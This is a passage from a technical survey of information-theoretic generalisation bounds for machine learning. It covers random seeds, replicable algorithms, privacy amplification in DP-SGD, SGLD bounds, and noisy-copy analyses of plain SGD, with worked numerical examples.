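This bound is never worse than the one with I(W;S). It gives 0 for the one-time pad, and 0.0032 for the leaky seeds if every leaky model reveals the same amount. But it depends on P_{S|W}, the distribution of the samples that could have led to a given model. Nobody can compute that for a neural network, whereas P_{W|S,r} only requires following the training algorithm forwards.

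### When the seed determines the model

How much the information grows depends on how much of the seed the analyst reveals. Take the noisy sample mean again, with 1,000 dimensions and noise whose standard deviation, 0.00447 per coordinate, equals that of the mean itself. Split the noise into two independent parts and condition on one of them:

| Share of the noise variance that is known | Information in nats |
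|---|---|
| 0% | 347 |
| 50% | 549 |
| 99% | 2,308 |
| 100% | infinite |

When the entire seed is known, W is a function of S alone. If W is discrete, the disintegrated mutual information therefore equals H(W|R = r), the entropy of the model as the sample varies. If the weights and data are continuous, the mutual information is generally infinite.

On a computer, the entropy cannot exceed the weights' bit length, but this limit of 22.2 million nats is too high to be useful. With 50,000 examples, a bound below 1 requires less than about 0.14 bits per weight. Ordinary training probably produces far more, because replacing one image changes the gradients, which changes at least the last digits of most weights. If every training set leads to a different model, the model determines the training set, and the information equals the training set's entropy, even if the network generalises perfectly.

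Analysts therefore condition on only as much of the seed as the calculation needs. Plain SGD adds no Gaussian noise, so once V is known, the initial weights may be the only remaining source of randomness. Partohaghighi addresses this by adding noise only in the proof, which leaves the algorithm unchanged.

### When the seed depends on the data

The argument uses independence of R and S twice. Without it, the identity becomes

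I(W;S|R) = I(W;S) + I(R;S|W) − I(R;S),

and conditioning can lower the information. If the seed is a copy of one data bit and the model is a copy of the seed, I(W;S) is ln 2 but I(W;S|R) is 0, because someone who knows the seed learns nothing more from the model. The theorem for a fixed seed also needs S to be n independent draws from D even when R = r is given. Here the seed fixes the data bit, so the theorem does not apply. The formula would give a bound of zero, although the model fits its training bit perfectly and is right on a new one only half the time.

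Keeping the best of many runs also makes the seed depend on the training data, and a bound that ignores this can fail. Suppose 100 untrained networks are each no better than guessing on a two-class problem, with unrelated errors, and we keep the one with the lowest error on 50,000 training labels. Each network depends only on its own seed, so a calculation that treats the winning seed as an ordinary one finds no information about the training data and gives a bound of zero. But the winner's training error is about 0.0056 below its true error. This gap is the standard deviation of a single network's training error, 0.0022, times 2.51, the expected maximum of 100 standard normal variables.

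Treating all 100 runs as one algorithm, whose seed is the full list of 100 seeds, fixes the problem. The list is independent of the data, even though the selected seed is not. Given the list, the choice of seed carries at most ln 100 nats of information about the data, and the bound is 0.0068, slightly above the true generalisation gap.

Samplers that favour examples with high loss cause the same problem, because they make the minibatch order depend on the data. The random numbers that drive such a sampler are still independent of S, so an analyst may condition on them but not on the resulting order.

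### Replicable algorithms

For some algorithms, revealing the seed costs almost nothing, because the seed comes close to fixing the model before any data arrive. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm ρ-reproducible if, for two independent samples S and S′ and one shared seed R,

P(A(S, R) = A(S′, R)) ≥ 1 − ρ.

An algorithm is now usually called "replicable" if it produces exactly the same output from entirely different data. The simplest way to achieve this is to round with a random offset.

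Suppose the task is to estimate what share of a population has some property, from 50,000 examples. The plain estimate has a standard deviation of up to 0.0022, and two samples rarely give exactly the same figure. Rounding to the midpoint of cells 0.1 wide usually makes the results agree, but if the true share lies on a boundary between cells, two runs will disagree half the time. If the seed shifts the whole grid by a random amount, two estimates a distance e apart fall into different cells with probability e/0.1. Estimates from two samples differ by 0.0025 on average, so the runs disagree about 2.5% of the time, wherever the true share lies. The rounding introduces an error of up to 0.05.

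If the true share is one half, the plain estimate carries 6.1 nats of information about the sample, while the rounded estimate carries about 0.04 nats on average, even when the offset is known. For most offsets, the rounded estimate carries practically none, because the nearest boundary is too far from the true share for sampling error to matter. For the few offsets that put a boundary right beside the true share, it carries up to ln 2 nats. A second definition by Impagliazzo and colleagues has the same structure, calling a seed good if one "canonical" output appears on nearly every sample and requiring most seeds to be good.

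Their proof that replicability implies generalisation needs no information theory. Imagine a second run with the same seed on a fresh sample S′. Its output W′ depends only on S′ and R, so it is independent of S, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it would to a model fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, L(W′) is at most L_S(W′) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The real output W equals W′ with probability at least 1 − ρ, so with probability at least 1 − ρ − δ over the sample and the seed,

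L(W) ≤ L_S(W) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.0055. With ρ = 0.025, the guarantee fails in at most 7.5% of runs. This is a single-draw bound, and using it does not require carrying out the second run.

Replicable answers also protect an analyst who asks a series of questions about the same data. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that if a ρ-replicable procedure answers each of m questions, the distribution of the record of questions and answers is within statistical distance (m − 1)ρ of the distribution that fresh data for each question would produce. With 20 questions and ρ = 0.001, the probability of any event in that record differs by at most 0.019 between the two cases.

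Replicability requires much more data. In the rounding example, cutting the rate of disagreement by a factor of ten without widening the cells takes 100 times as many examples. No other method avoids this dependence on the rate of disagreement. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that a ρ-replicable algorithm needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) flips to tell whether a coin's probability of heads is 1/2 + τ or 1/2 − τ. Without replicability, on the order of 1/τ² flips are enough for a fixed failure rate.

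Sharing the whole seed never makes agreement less likely. For a seed r, let q_r(w) be the probability, over samples, that the output is w. Two runs that share a seed agree with probability Σ_w q_r(w)², averaged over r. Two runs with separate seeds agree with probability Σ_w (E_R[q_R(w)])². The second probability is never larger, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The difference can be large. If an algorithm ignores its data and returns its random initial weights, two runs always agree when they share a seed and practically never agree when their seeds are separate.

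*Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) studies runs that do not share a seed, for instance because nobody recorded it. The corresponding property, global stability, may hold only 1% of the time, while an experimenter would want 99%. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) cites tasks for which no algorithm is replicable in this stronger sense. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that even a recorded seed may not be enough, because a subroutine that uses more random bits on some samples than on others changes where the next subroutine starts reading the random string. They avoid this by giving each subroutine its own block of bits.

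Training a network by SGD falls far short of the definition, because two samples produce different weights whatever the seed. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, under which two runs with shared randomness may make different predictions on a small part of the distribution. A network could satisfy this requirement even if the two runs had no weights in common, but the proof above no longer applies as written, because the predictions of W and W′ may differ on exactly the training examples.

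### Secret and published minibatch orders

Replication calls for a public seed, but some privacy guarantees require part of the seed to stay secret. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if removing any one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. DP-SGD, the standard private version of SGD, adds noise to the gradient of each minibatch. Choosing the minibatches at random gives further protection, an effect known as privacy amplification by subsampling.

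Suppose that each record enters a batch independently with probability p, and that a step is ε-private for the records it uses. Let Q(E) be the probability that the output falls in a set E when a certain record does not exist. If the record exists, it stays out of the batch with probability 1 − p, and nothing changes. With probability p it enters, and the probability of E is at most e^ε Q(E). Someone who sees only the output faces the mixture:

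P(E) ≤ (1 − p)Q(E) + p e^ε Q(E) = (1 + p(e^ε − 1)) Q(E).

A similar calculation covers the opposite direction, so the step is private at level ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), the formula in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). With ε = 1 and p = 0.01 (batches of about 500 out of 50,000), the level falls from 1 to 0.017.

An attacker who has the minibatch order knows whether the record was in the batch, so the output distribution is no longer a mixture of the two cases. If the record was in the batch, the privacy level is 1 again, and differential privacy has to cover that case however rare it is.

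A known order still loosens the generalisation bounds, though less, because they average over orders. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation four times the largest effect of one record. When a step uses the record, the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it is at most 1/32, or 0.031 nats. If the order is known and p = 0.01, this averages 0.00031 nats per step. If the order is secret, the formula in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) gives at most 0.0000125 nats, 25 times less, because the divergence then scales with p² instead of p. A generalisation bound that conditions on V loses this reduction, but the algorithm and its true generalisation gap stay the same, whereas publishing the order gives attackers information they can use.

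Many training runs don't draw their batches the way the privacy calculation assumes. According to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024), a standard way to form minibatches is to go through the data in a fixed order in batches of equal size, while the reported privacy figures commonly assume that each record enters each batch at random. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls this practice "common, though inaccurate".

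Even the size of each batch can leak information. When records enter at random, the batch size varies, with a standard deviation of about 22 in the example above. The amplification theorems assume that nobody sees this size, but a server that combines messages from many phones can count them. Feldman and colleagues hide the count by adding a random number of dummy records that contribute nothing to the gradient. In their experiments, with a well-chosen distribution for that number, the extra privacy loss fell below 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. Here that would mean about 22 dummies for every 500 real records.

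## Noisy gradient methods with a known minibatch order

SGLD has become the main test case for information-theoretic bounds because the Gaussian noise in every step lets analysts bound the information one step at a time.

### The update and its three sources of randomness

SGLD follows the rule

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜ g(Wₜ, Bₜ) + τₜ εₜ, with τₜ² = 2ηₜ/βₜ,

for t = 1, …, T, and returns W = W_{T+1}. As in SGD, ηₜ is the step size and g(Wₜ, Bₜ) is the average gradient over the minibatch Bₜ. The new term contains εₜ, a fresh vector of d independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. The inverse temperature βₜ sets the amount of noise: a high β means little noise, and plain SGD is the limit as β goes to infinity.

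The seed therefore consists of the initial weights W₁, the minibatch order V and the noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_T. If every step uses the full training set, V is not needed and the method is called Langevin dynamics.

The noise variance is proportional to the step size so that halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the balance between gradient and noise unchanged. In the limit of very small steps, with light regularisation and enough time, the weights follow Xu and Raginsky's Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to Q(w) exp(−β L_S(w)).

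### From the final weights to single steps

The distribution of the final weights has no usable formula, because it results from thousands of steps that depend on one another. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, avoid it by bounding the information in the whole trajectory instead. The final weights are part of the trajectory, so they cannot carry more information than it does, and the chain rule splits the trajectory's information into steps:

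I(W;S) ≤ I(W₁, …, W_{T+1}; S) = Σₜ I(Wₜ₊₁; S | W₁, …, Wₜ).

The initial weights contribute nothing because they are independent of the data. Each remaining term is the information about the data that one step adds. It equals the entropy of Wₜ₊₁ given the earlier weights minus its entropy given both the earlier weights and the data.

Suppose that no gradient is longer than M, for instance because the algorithm clips them. Given the earlier weights, the move Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ then has an expected squared length of at most ηₜ²M² + dτₜ². Among all distributions with that expected squared length, the normal distribution has the largest entropy. The entropy that remains once the data are known is at least that of the noise alone. Subtracting the two gives

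I(Wₜ₊₁; S | W₁, …, Wₜ) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + ηₜ²M²/(dτₜ²)) ≤ ηₜ²M²/(2τₜ²).

Communication engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a noisy channel with limited signal power. Here the gradient is the signal. The number of weights d has disappeared from the last expression, so a larger network does not by itself give a larger bound. Inserting the sum into the theorem of Xu and Raginsky gives

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ sqrt( (σ²/n) Σₜ ηₜ²M²/τₜ² ).

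The main example in Pensia and colleagues' paper uses one training example per step, step size c/t at step t, and noise variance equal to the step size, so β = 2. With c = M = 1, n = 50,000 and 100 passes through the data, the step sizes add up to about 16. The information is then at most 8 nats, and the gap for the 0–1 loss is at most 0.009.

The bound is excellent, but the algorithm is nearly useless, because all the gradients together can move the weights by at most 16, while the noise moves them by about 4,000 in a network with a million weights. With a more realistic β = 50,000 and a constant step size of 0.001, each step can reveal 12.5 nats, and the bound becomes vacuous after 8,000 steps, less than a fifth of the first pass.

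The argument covers any output computed from the trajectory, such as an average of the last thousand weight vectors. For a method with momentum, Pensia and colleagues treat velocity and weights as one longer vector and add noise to both, which doubles the bound on the information. They also let the sampler choose examples by their content, as long as the choice does not depend on the current weights. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) uses a different measure of dependence in the same set-up to obtain high-probability guarantees.

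The mutual information depends strongly on how the noise is distributed. It can be infinite if the noise always has length 1 and only its direction is random. If the noise is instead uniform over a ball of radius 1, the mutual information is finite, but the bound is d ln(1 + M) nats per step, or 693,000 nats for d = 1,000,000 weights and M = 1.

### Counting only the steps that use an example

Bu and colleagues combine the step-by-step argument with their bound for individual examples. They fix the minibatch order V and bound the disintegrated information that W carries about a single example Zᵢ.

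Take batches of one example. With V known, each past step depended on only one example, so examples that were independent before training remain independent once the past weights are known. A step that uses Zⱼ therefore reveals nothing new about Zᵢ. Only the steps that use Zᵢ itself contribute to the sum, and each contributes at most the amount that Pensia and colleagues found:

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ E_V[ (σ/n) Σᵢ sqrt( Σ_{t: Vₜ = i} ηₜ²M²/τₜ² ) ].

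The argument needs one more step for larger batches, because examples in the same batch become dependent once the weights reveal the sum of their gradients. Also conditioning on the other n − 1 examples removes this problem and never lowers the information about Zᵢ. In a batch of size b, one example contributes at most M/b to the average gradient, so each use of that example adds at most ηₜ²M²/(2b²τₜ²) nats.

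The new bound improves on the earlier one by taking square roots before averaging. With step sizes c/t, noise variance c/t and a single pass, the example used at step t contributes sqrt(cM²/t). The sum of 1/√t over n steps is below 2√n, so the new bound is at most 2σM·sqrt(c/n). The earlier bound puts the sum of 1/t, which is roughly ln n, under a single root and gives about σM·sqrt(c ln n/n). The new bound is smaller because the first few steps, which are large and reveal the most, reveal information only about the few examples they use.

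Bu and colleagues show that the improvement is of order sqrt(ln n) for any fixed number of passes. It is modest in practice. The table gives both bounds for n = 50,000 as multiples of σM·sqrt(c/n), assuming the same order in every pass.

| Passes through the data | Pensia and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 3.06 |

With constant step size η, constant noise τ and one visit to each example per pass, this bound equals the earlier one. After K passes, every example has contributed K equal terms, so all n square roots are the same and their average is σM·sqrt(Kη²/τ²). The earlier formula gives the same value because it divides the sum of nK equal terms by n under the root.

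When training uses each example only once, *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) exploits the independence between an example and all weights before the step that uses it. The paper derives separate bounds for sub-Gaussian losses, bounded losses and losses assumed only to have finite variance.

Fixing V makes the bound less general, because the order must now be independent of the data. Two larger weaknesses remain from the original argument. Bu and colleagues note that their bound no longer falls as n grows if β is set in proportion to n, as practitioners often do, because this leaves much less noise. The bound also still contains M, the largest possible gradient. Negrea and colleagues object that M is prohibitively large or even infinite for deep networks.

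### Predicting each step from the other examples

Negrea and colleagues replace M with a quantity measurable during training. They hold out a random training example Z_J and ask how well the other n − 1 examples predict the path of SGLD. On average over J, the training loss on Z_J equals the training loss on the whole sample, so a bound on the gap for this one example also bounds the expected gap.

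Their prior for the trajectory uses the minibatch order and all the other examples. Such a data-dependent prior is legitimate because everything in it is independent of Z_J. It starts from the same initial weights as the real algorithm, and the prediction then proceeds as follows:

- If the minibatch does not contain Z_J, the prior uses exactly the same gradient as the algorithm. The two normal distributions coincide, and the KL divergence for that step is zero.
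- If the minibatch contains Z_J, the prior replaces the missing gradient with the average gradient of the other n − 1 examples. The predicted mean is then off by ηₜξₜ, where

ξₜ = (1/b)[ ∇ℓ(Wₜ, Z_J) − average of ∇ℓ(Wₜ, Zᵢ) over i ≠ J ].

The length of ξₜ is the gradient incoherence. Here ℓ is the loss used for training, such as cross-entropy, which may differ from the 0–1 loss whose gap the theorem bounds. The formula for two normal distributions with equal variance gives a divergence of ηₜ²‖ξₜ‖²/(2τₜ²) = βₜηₜ‖ξₜ‖²/4. For a loss in [0, 1], the result is

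E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ E[ sqrt( Σ_{t: J ∈ Bₜ} βₜηₜ E‖ξₜ‖²/8 ) ],

where the inner expectation averages over the noise, with the data and V fixed. (The printed theorem has 16 instead of 8, because of a slip in the one-step divergence; the worked example in the paper's appendix has the correct divergence.)

Suppose every example's gradient has length 10 but differs from the average gradient by a vector of length 1. A bound based on squared gradient lengths contains 100, while the squared difference is only 1. Almost any sample from the same distribution would have moved the weights in the direction of the average gradient, so that movement carries little information about the particular sample used.

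For example, with 50,000 examples, batches of 100, a step size of 0.004 and β = 50,000, 15 passes take 7,500 steps, and the held-out example appears in 15 of them. If its gradient differs from the average by a vector of length 1, each appearance adds 0.005 nats, and the bound is 0.19. Differences of length 5.2 or more would make the bound vacuous.

Negrea and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 to 60,000 training examples and batches of 100 or 200. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST and small convolutional networks on all three datasets, for 15 to 50 passes through the data and with 20 to 50 runs each. The squared incoherence was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the minibatch gradient, the quantity used in an earlier bound by Mou and colleagues.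 Part of that difference arises because the held-out example makes up only a hundredth or less of its batch.

The networks did learn, with the convolutional network reaching 2.03% test error on MNIST and 29.9% on CIFAR-10, and training errors of 1.81% and 6.9%. In these runs β rose quickly from 10 to a maximum of 55,000, which is about n. At that maximum and a step size of 0.004, the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of 0.0004. More noise reduces the real gap as well as the bound, but it makes training harder. In one comparison on MNIST, five passes with the noisier schedule gave a gap of 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.9, but a training error of 5.18% instead of 3.21%.

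### Using the trajectory to improve the prediction

The sum of squared incoherences still grows as long as training continues, and much of this growth counts the same information again. If the first thousand steps have already revealed the held-out example, later steps that use it add little information, but each adds a full term to the bound.

Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, remove this repetition for full-batch Langevin dynamics. They work in a framework that pairs each training example with an unused one. Their prior has access to all the other training examples and to two candidates for the remaining place, without the information of which one the algorithm used. Before each step, it compares how well the two candidates explain the weights so far, and it weights their gradients accordingly. The bound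 is

E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/(n√2)) E[ sqrt( Σₜ βₜηₜ E[‖ζₜ‖² qₜ²] ) ],

where ζₜ is the difference between the two candidates' gradients and qₜ is the weight on the wrong candidate. At the start qₜ is 1/2. As evidence accumulates it falls towards zero, and the sum almost stops growing. Large gradient differences increase the early terms, but they also make the right candidate easier to identify.

Haghifam and colleagues compared their bound with that of Negrea and colleagues and with one by Li, Luo and Qiao that uses squared gradient lengths. They trained on 20,000 examples (15,000 for CIFAR-10) for 700 to 2,300 steps and averaged over 100 runs. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last row uses the best weighting rule they found.

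| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Measured gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Li, Luo and Qiao | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Negrea and colleagues | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| Haghifam and colleagues | 39 | 13 | 41 | 63 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-10, where the network overfits badly. After about 600 steps, the right candidate can almost always be identified from the weights, and the bound levels off at roughly twice the measured gap. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the two candidates have such similar effects that comparing them is only slightly better than guessing. The new bound is therefore not far below the old one and remains more than 20 times the measured gap.

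These runs used very little noise. The published schedules imply that by the last step β was about 230 times n for the fully connected network and more than 7,000 times n for CIFAR-10. The bounds can therefore stay below 100% without heavy noise, at least for a couple of thousand full-batch steps. But they do not certify any single network, because they limit an average over samples and the figures are estimates from repeated training runs.

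### Bounds that stay finite as training continues

Even a perfect prior for the trajectory leaves one source of looseness, because the final weights may have lost information that the trajectory still contains. A problem with an exact solution shows how much each simplification costs. Let the data be normal vectors with 1,000 coordinates of variance 1, and run Langevin dynamics on the loss ½‖w − z‖², with n = β = 50,000 and a step size of 0.01. After 10,000 steps the information about the sample is as follows:

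| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Information in the final weights | 345 |
| Information in the whole trajectory | 1,966 |
| Sum over steps when the prior ignores earlier steps | 25,000 |

The first figure has settled, while the second grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and the last grows in proportion to the number of steps. Each step pulls the weights towards the sample mean and adds fresh noise, so the effect of earlier noise fades and the weights remain scattered around that mean. Using the trajectory in the prior, as Haghifam and colleagues do, can at best reduce the sum from 25,000 to 1,966. Getting closer to 345 requires an argument about the final weights themselves.

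Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, gave time-independent bounds without requiring a convex loss. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) obtains a bound of order 1/√n by tracking how the distribution of the weights changes over time. This bound stays finite even as the step size goes to zero, whereas the earlier bounds shrink with n only if the step size falls fast enough during training.

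Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) give a much shorter argument in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. They consider the continuous-time limit, started from a distribution Q that matches the regularisation. With weight decay, for example, Q is a normal distribution. Let P_t be the distribution of the weights at time t for a given sample, and let G be the Gibbs distribution, whose density relative to Q is exp(−β L_S(w))/C for a constant C.

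The process leaves G unchanged. Running two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them, a fact that Harel and colleagues relate to the second law of thermodynamics. It follows that KL(P_t‖G) ≤ KL(Q‖G). Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(P_t‖Q) = KL(P_t‖G) − β E_{P_t}[L_S] − ln C,

KL(Q‖G) = β E_Q[L_S] + ln C.

Combining the three lines cancels the constant and leaves

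KL(P_t‖Q) ≤ β( E_Q[L_S] − E_{P_t}[L_S] ) ≤ β E_Q[L_S].

The divergence from the starting point is therefore at most β times the initial training loss, however long training lasts. A PAC-Bayes theorem turns this into a bound on the gap, averaged over the noise, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample:

sqrt( (β E_Q[L_S] + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The formula does not include gradients, the number of weights or the training time. It also does not involve a minibatch order, because the proof requires the same random rule at every moment, and a known order would give each step its own rule.

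The only requirement is on the temperature. An untrained classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.15 at β = 1,000 and 1.07 at β = n. The divergence allowed at β = n is 50,000 × ln 10 nats, exactly the information needed to store a random label for every training image, so the bound cannot rule out complete memorisation at that temperature.

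### How much noise the current bounds need

Bounds of this type hold equally for true and random labels, so for a network large enough to fit random labels they must become vacuous once β is large enough to allow it. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, place this limit at around β = n and go beyond it by using the training loss at higher temperatures. For the Gibbs distribution G_β, they show that

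KL(G_β‖Q) = ∫₀^β ( m(γ) − m(β) ) dγ,

where m(γ) is the mean training loss at inverse temperature γ. The divergence is thus an area under the curve of training loss against β. True labels follow patterns that even a very noisy algorithm can find, so the loss falls early and the area is small. Random labels require the precise placement of many weights, which is possible only when the noise is low.

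For a model with zero training loss, the bound on its error is 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n, where A is the area. Let n = 8,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the mean loss falls linearly from 0.5 to zero as β increases. If it reaches zero at β = 2,000, the area is 500 and the bound is 0.13, and raising β further changes neither. If it reaches zero only at β = 64,000, the area is 16,000 and the bound is 4, which is vacuous.

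Maurer and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained with SGLD on 8,000 images at β up to 64,000, eight times n. When the MNIST task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the training error on true labels had already fallen from 50% to 17% at β = 500. On the full ten-class task, they report an error bound of 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and a bound of 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. They also extend the result of Harel and colleagues by showing that the bound on the divergence moves from β times the initial loss towards the area under the curve as the process approaches the Gibbs distribution.

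The reported percentages are not guarantees, because SGLD with ordinary step sizes only approximates the Gibbs distribution, and nobody can compute how inaccurate the approximation is for a real network. Maurer and colleagues therefore train a second time on random labels, where the true error is known, and rescale the area until the bound is correct there. They then apply the same factor to the true labels. The rescaled bounds held in every case they tried, but the theoretical support for the rescaling is a sketch for linear regression.

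Other recent work also uses the theory more as a guide to generalisation than as a guarantee. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies an SGLD bound based on gradient lengths to diffusion models, which generate images and similar data by removing noise. The bound was larger than the measured generalisation gap, but the paper concludes that gradient lengths are a useful indicator of generalisation, including for the Adam optimiser, which adds no Gaussian noise.

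A rigorous version of the calculation by Maurer and colleagues would need far smaller steps. For their smallest network, which has 392,500 weights, the step size would have to be about 10⁻⁷, assuming favourable values for the unknown constants. This is about 40,000 times smaller than the 0.004 that Negrea and colleagues used on MNIST, and training would take correspondingly longer.

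## Ordinary SGD, which adds no noise to its steps

Most practitioners train with plain SGD or a close variant, but the step-by-step argument behind the SGLD bounds gives no finite bound for plain SGD. Theorists therefore apply the argument to a noisy copy of the training run that exists only in the proof, then add the difference in loss between the copy and the real network to the resulting bound.

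### Why the SGLD argument fails

The SGLD bounds divide the squared error in predicting each step by the variance of the noise, so without noise they are infinite unless every prediction is perfect.

In SGD, once the initial weights W₁ and the minibatch order V are known, the next weights, W₂ = W₁ − η₁g(W₁, B₁), are an exact function of the first batch, B₁. Anyone who knows W₁ can subtract it from W₂ and recover the gradient exactly. Hiding V does not help, because W₂ then takes one of finitely many values, each an exact function of some batch. Hiding W₁ does spread out the distribution of the final weights, but nobody can calculate that distribution for a real network.

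One workaround is to replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation whose Gaussian noise imitates the randomness of the minibatches, as *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) does. The SGLD techniques then apply directly. However, the guarantee covers the equation, and it extends to SGD only as far as the two behave alike.

### A noisy copy that exists only in the proof

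Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the algorithm alone. Beside the real weights Wₜ they define a second path that starts at the same point and follows

W̃ₜ₊₁ = W̃ₜ − ηₜ g(Wₜ, Bₜ) + τₜεₜ,

where εₜ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient is the one that SGD computed at the real weights Wₜ, so this virtual noise never affects training. The copy is always the real weights plus the noise accumulated so far, W̃ₜ = Wₜ + ξₜ.

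Write W̃ for the end of the noisy path. Adding and subtracting its losses gives

E[L(W) − L_S(W)] = E[L(W̃) − L_S(W̃)] + F,

F = E[L_S(W̃) − L_S(W)] − E[L(W̃) − L(W)].

Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds the copy's generalisation gap by sqrt(2σ² I(W̃;S)/n), where the mutual information I(W̃;S) is finite because the copy contains Gaussian noise. The flatness term F compares how much the noise raises the training loss with how much it raises the expected loss. It is small if the final weights lie in a flat region, where moving them barely changes either loss.

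The chain rule again splits the information into steps, but there is a complication that SGLD does not have. Knowing W̃ₜ does not reveal the real weights Wₜ at which SGD computed its gradient. Neu and colleagues compare the step with that of a second run, trained on fresh data, whose noisy copy happens to be at the same point. The two gradients differ because the data differ, and also because different real weights lie behind the shared noisy position. The resulting bound has one term for each cause:

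|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ sqrt( (8σ²/n) Σₜ (ηₜ²/τₜ²)(vₜ + sₜ) ) + |F|,

vₜ = E‖g(Wₜ, Bₜ) − ∇L(Wₜ)‖²,

sₜ = E‖∇L(Wₜ + ξₜ) − ∇L(Wₜ)‖².

(The printed theorem has 4 instead of 8 because of an error in summing the proof's terms.) The square root is the trajectory term, where vₜ measures how much minibatch gradients differ from the gradient of the expected loss, and sₜ measures how much that gradient changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights.

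More virtual noise hides the data better and shrinks the factor 1/τₜ², but it also moves the copy further from the real network and raises F. The inequality holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so an analyst can pick the best one without retraining the network. In SGLD, the noise level is a setting of the algorithm. Neu and colleagues derive a similar bound for SGLD without sₜ or F, but the noise worsens the training error instead.

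For a smooth loss and a single pass through the data, the bound falls as n^(−1/3) with batches of fixed size and step sizes of order 1/n. With batches of about √n examples and step sizes of order 1/√n, it falls as 1/√n. With small batches and the more usual step size of order 1/√n, it does not go to zero.

### Wang and Mao's bound

The term sₜ tends to grow throughout training because the virtual noise accumulates. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove it by dropping the second run. They compare each gradient with one fixed vector, its average, and then apply the entropy argument that Pensia and colleagues used for SGLD. A step reveals at most

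(d/2) ln(1 + ηₜ²uₜ/(dτₜ²)) ≤ ηₜ²uₜ/(2τₜ²) nats,

where uₜ, the gradient dispersion, is the variance of the minibatch gradient over both samples and training runs. Early in training uₜ can be much larger than vₜ, because different runs are at different weights. As the gradients shrink the two become similar, and sₜ is gone.

To evaluate the flatness term, Wang and Mao expand the loss to second order around the final weights. With the same τ at each of T steps, the accumulated noise has variance τ²T per weight. It raises the training loss by about τ²Th/2, where h is the expected trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives in each weight. They also assume that the noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, which lets them drop the second half of F. The bound becomes

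sqrt( (σ²/(nτ²)) Σₜ ηₜ²uₜ ) + τ²Th/2.

Suppose n = 50,000, the loss lies in [0, 1], and training takes 10,000 steps of size 0.01, with an average dispersion of 0.01 and h = 10.

| Virtual noise τ | Trajectory term | Flatness term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00065 | 0.344 | 0.021 | 0.365 |
| 0.0013 | 0.172 | 0.085 | 0.257 |
| 0.0026 | 0.086 | 0.338 | 0.424 |

At the best noise level the trajectory term is always twice the flatness term, and the bound equals

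(3/2) · ( σ²Th Σₜ ηₜ²uₜ / n )^(1/3).

Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as much data or an eighth of the curvature.

Wang and Mao estimated this formula for a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST and for AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the share of random labels, and the estimate followed the measured gap in every case. It fell as the networks grew wider, whereas bounds based on counting parameters rise. Their plots use a logarithmic scale, so the estimate could follow the trend and still be several times too large. The estimates are not guarantees, because Wang and Mao took σ from the range of losses seen during training and the dispersion from single batches.

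With noisy labels, the dispersion followed an unexpected pattern, first falling, then rising to a peak and falling again. The low point before the peak came when training and test accuracy began to separate, which suggests that the network had found the general patterns and was starting to memorise individual labels.

### The wrong trend with batch size

Small batches often produce networks that generalise better, but they increase the trajectory term because each gradient varies more and each pass takes more steps. Neu and colleagues acknowledged that their bound improves with larger batches, contrary to experience.

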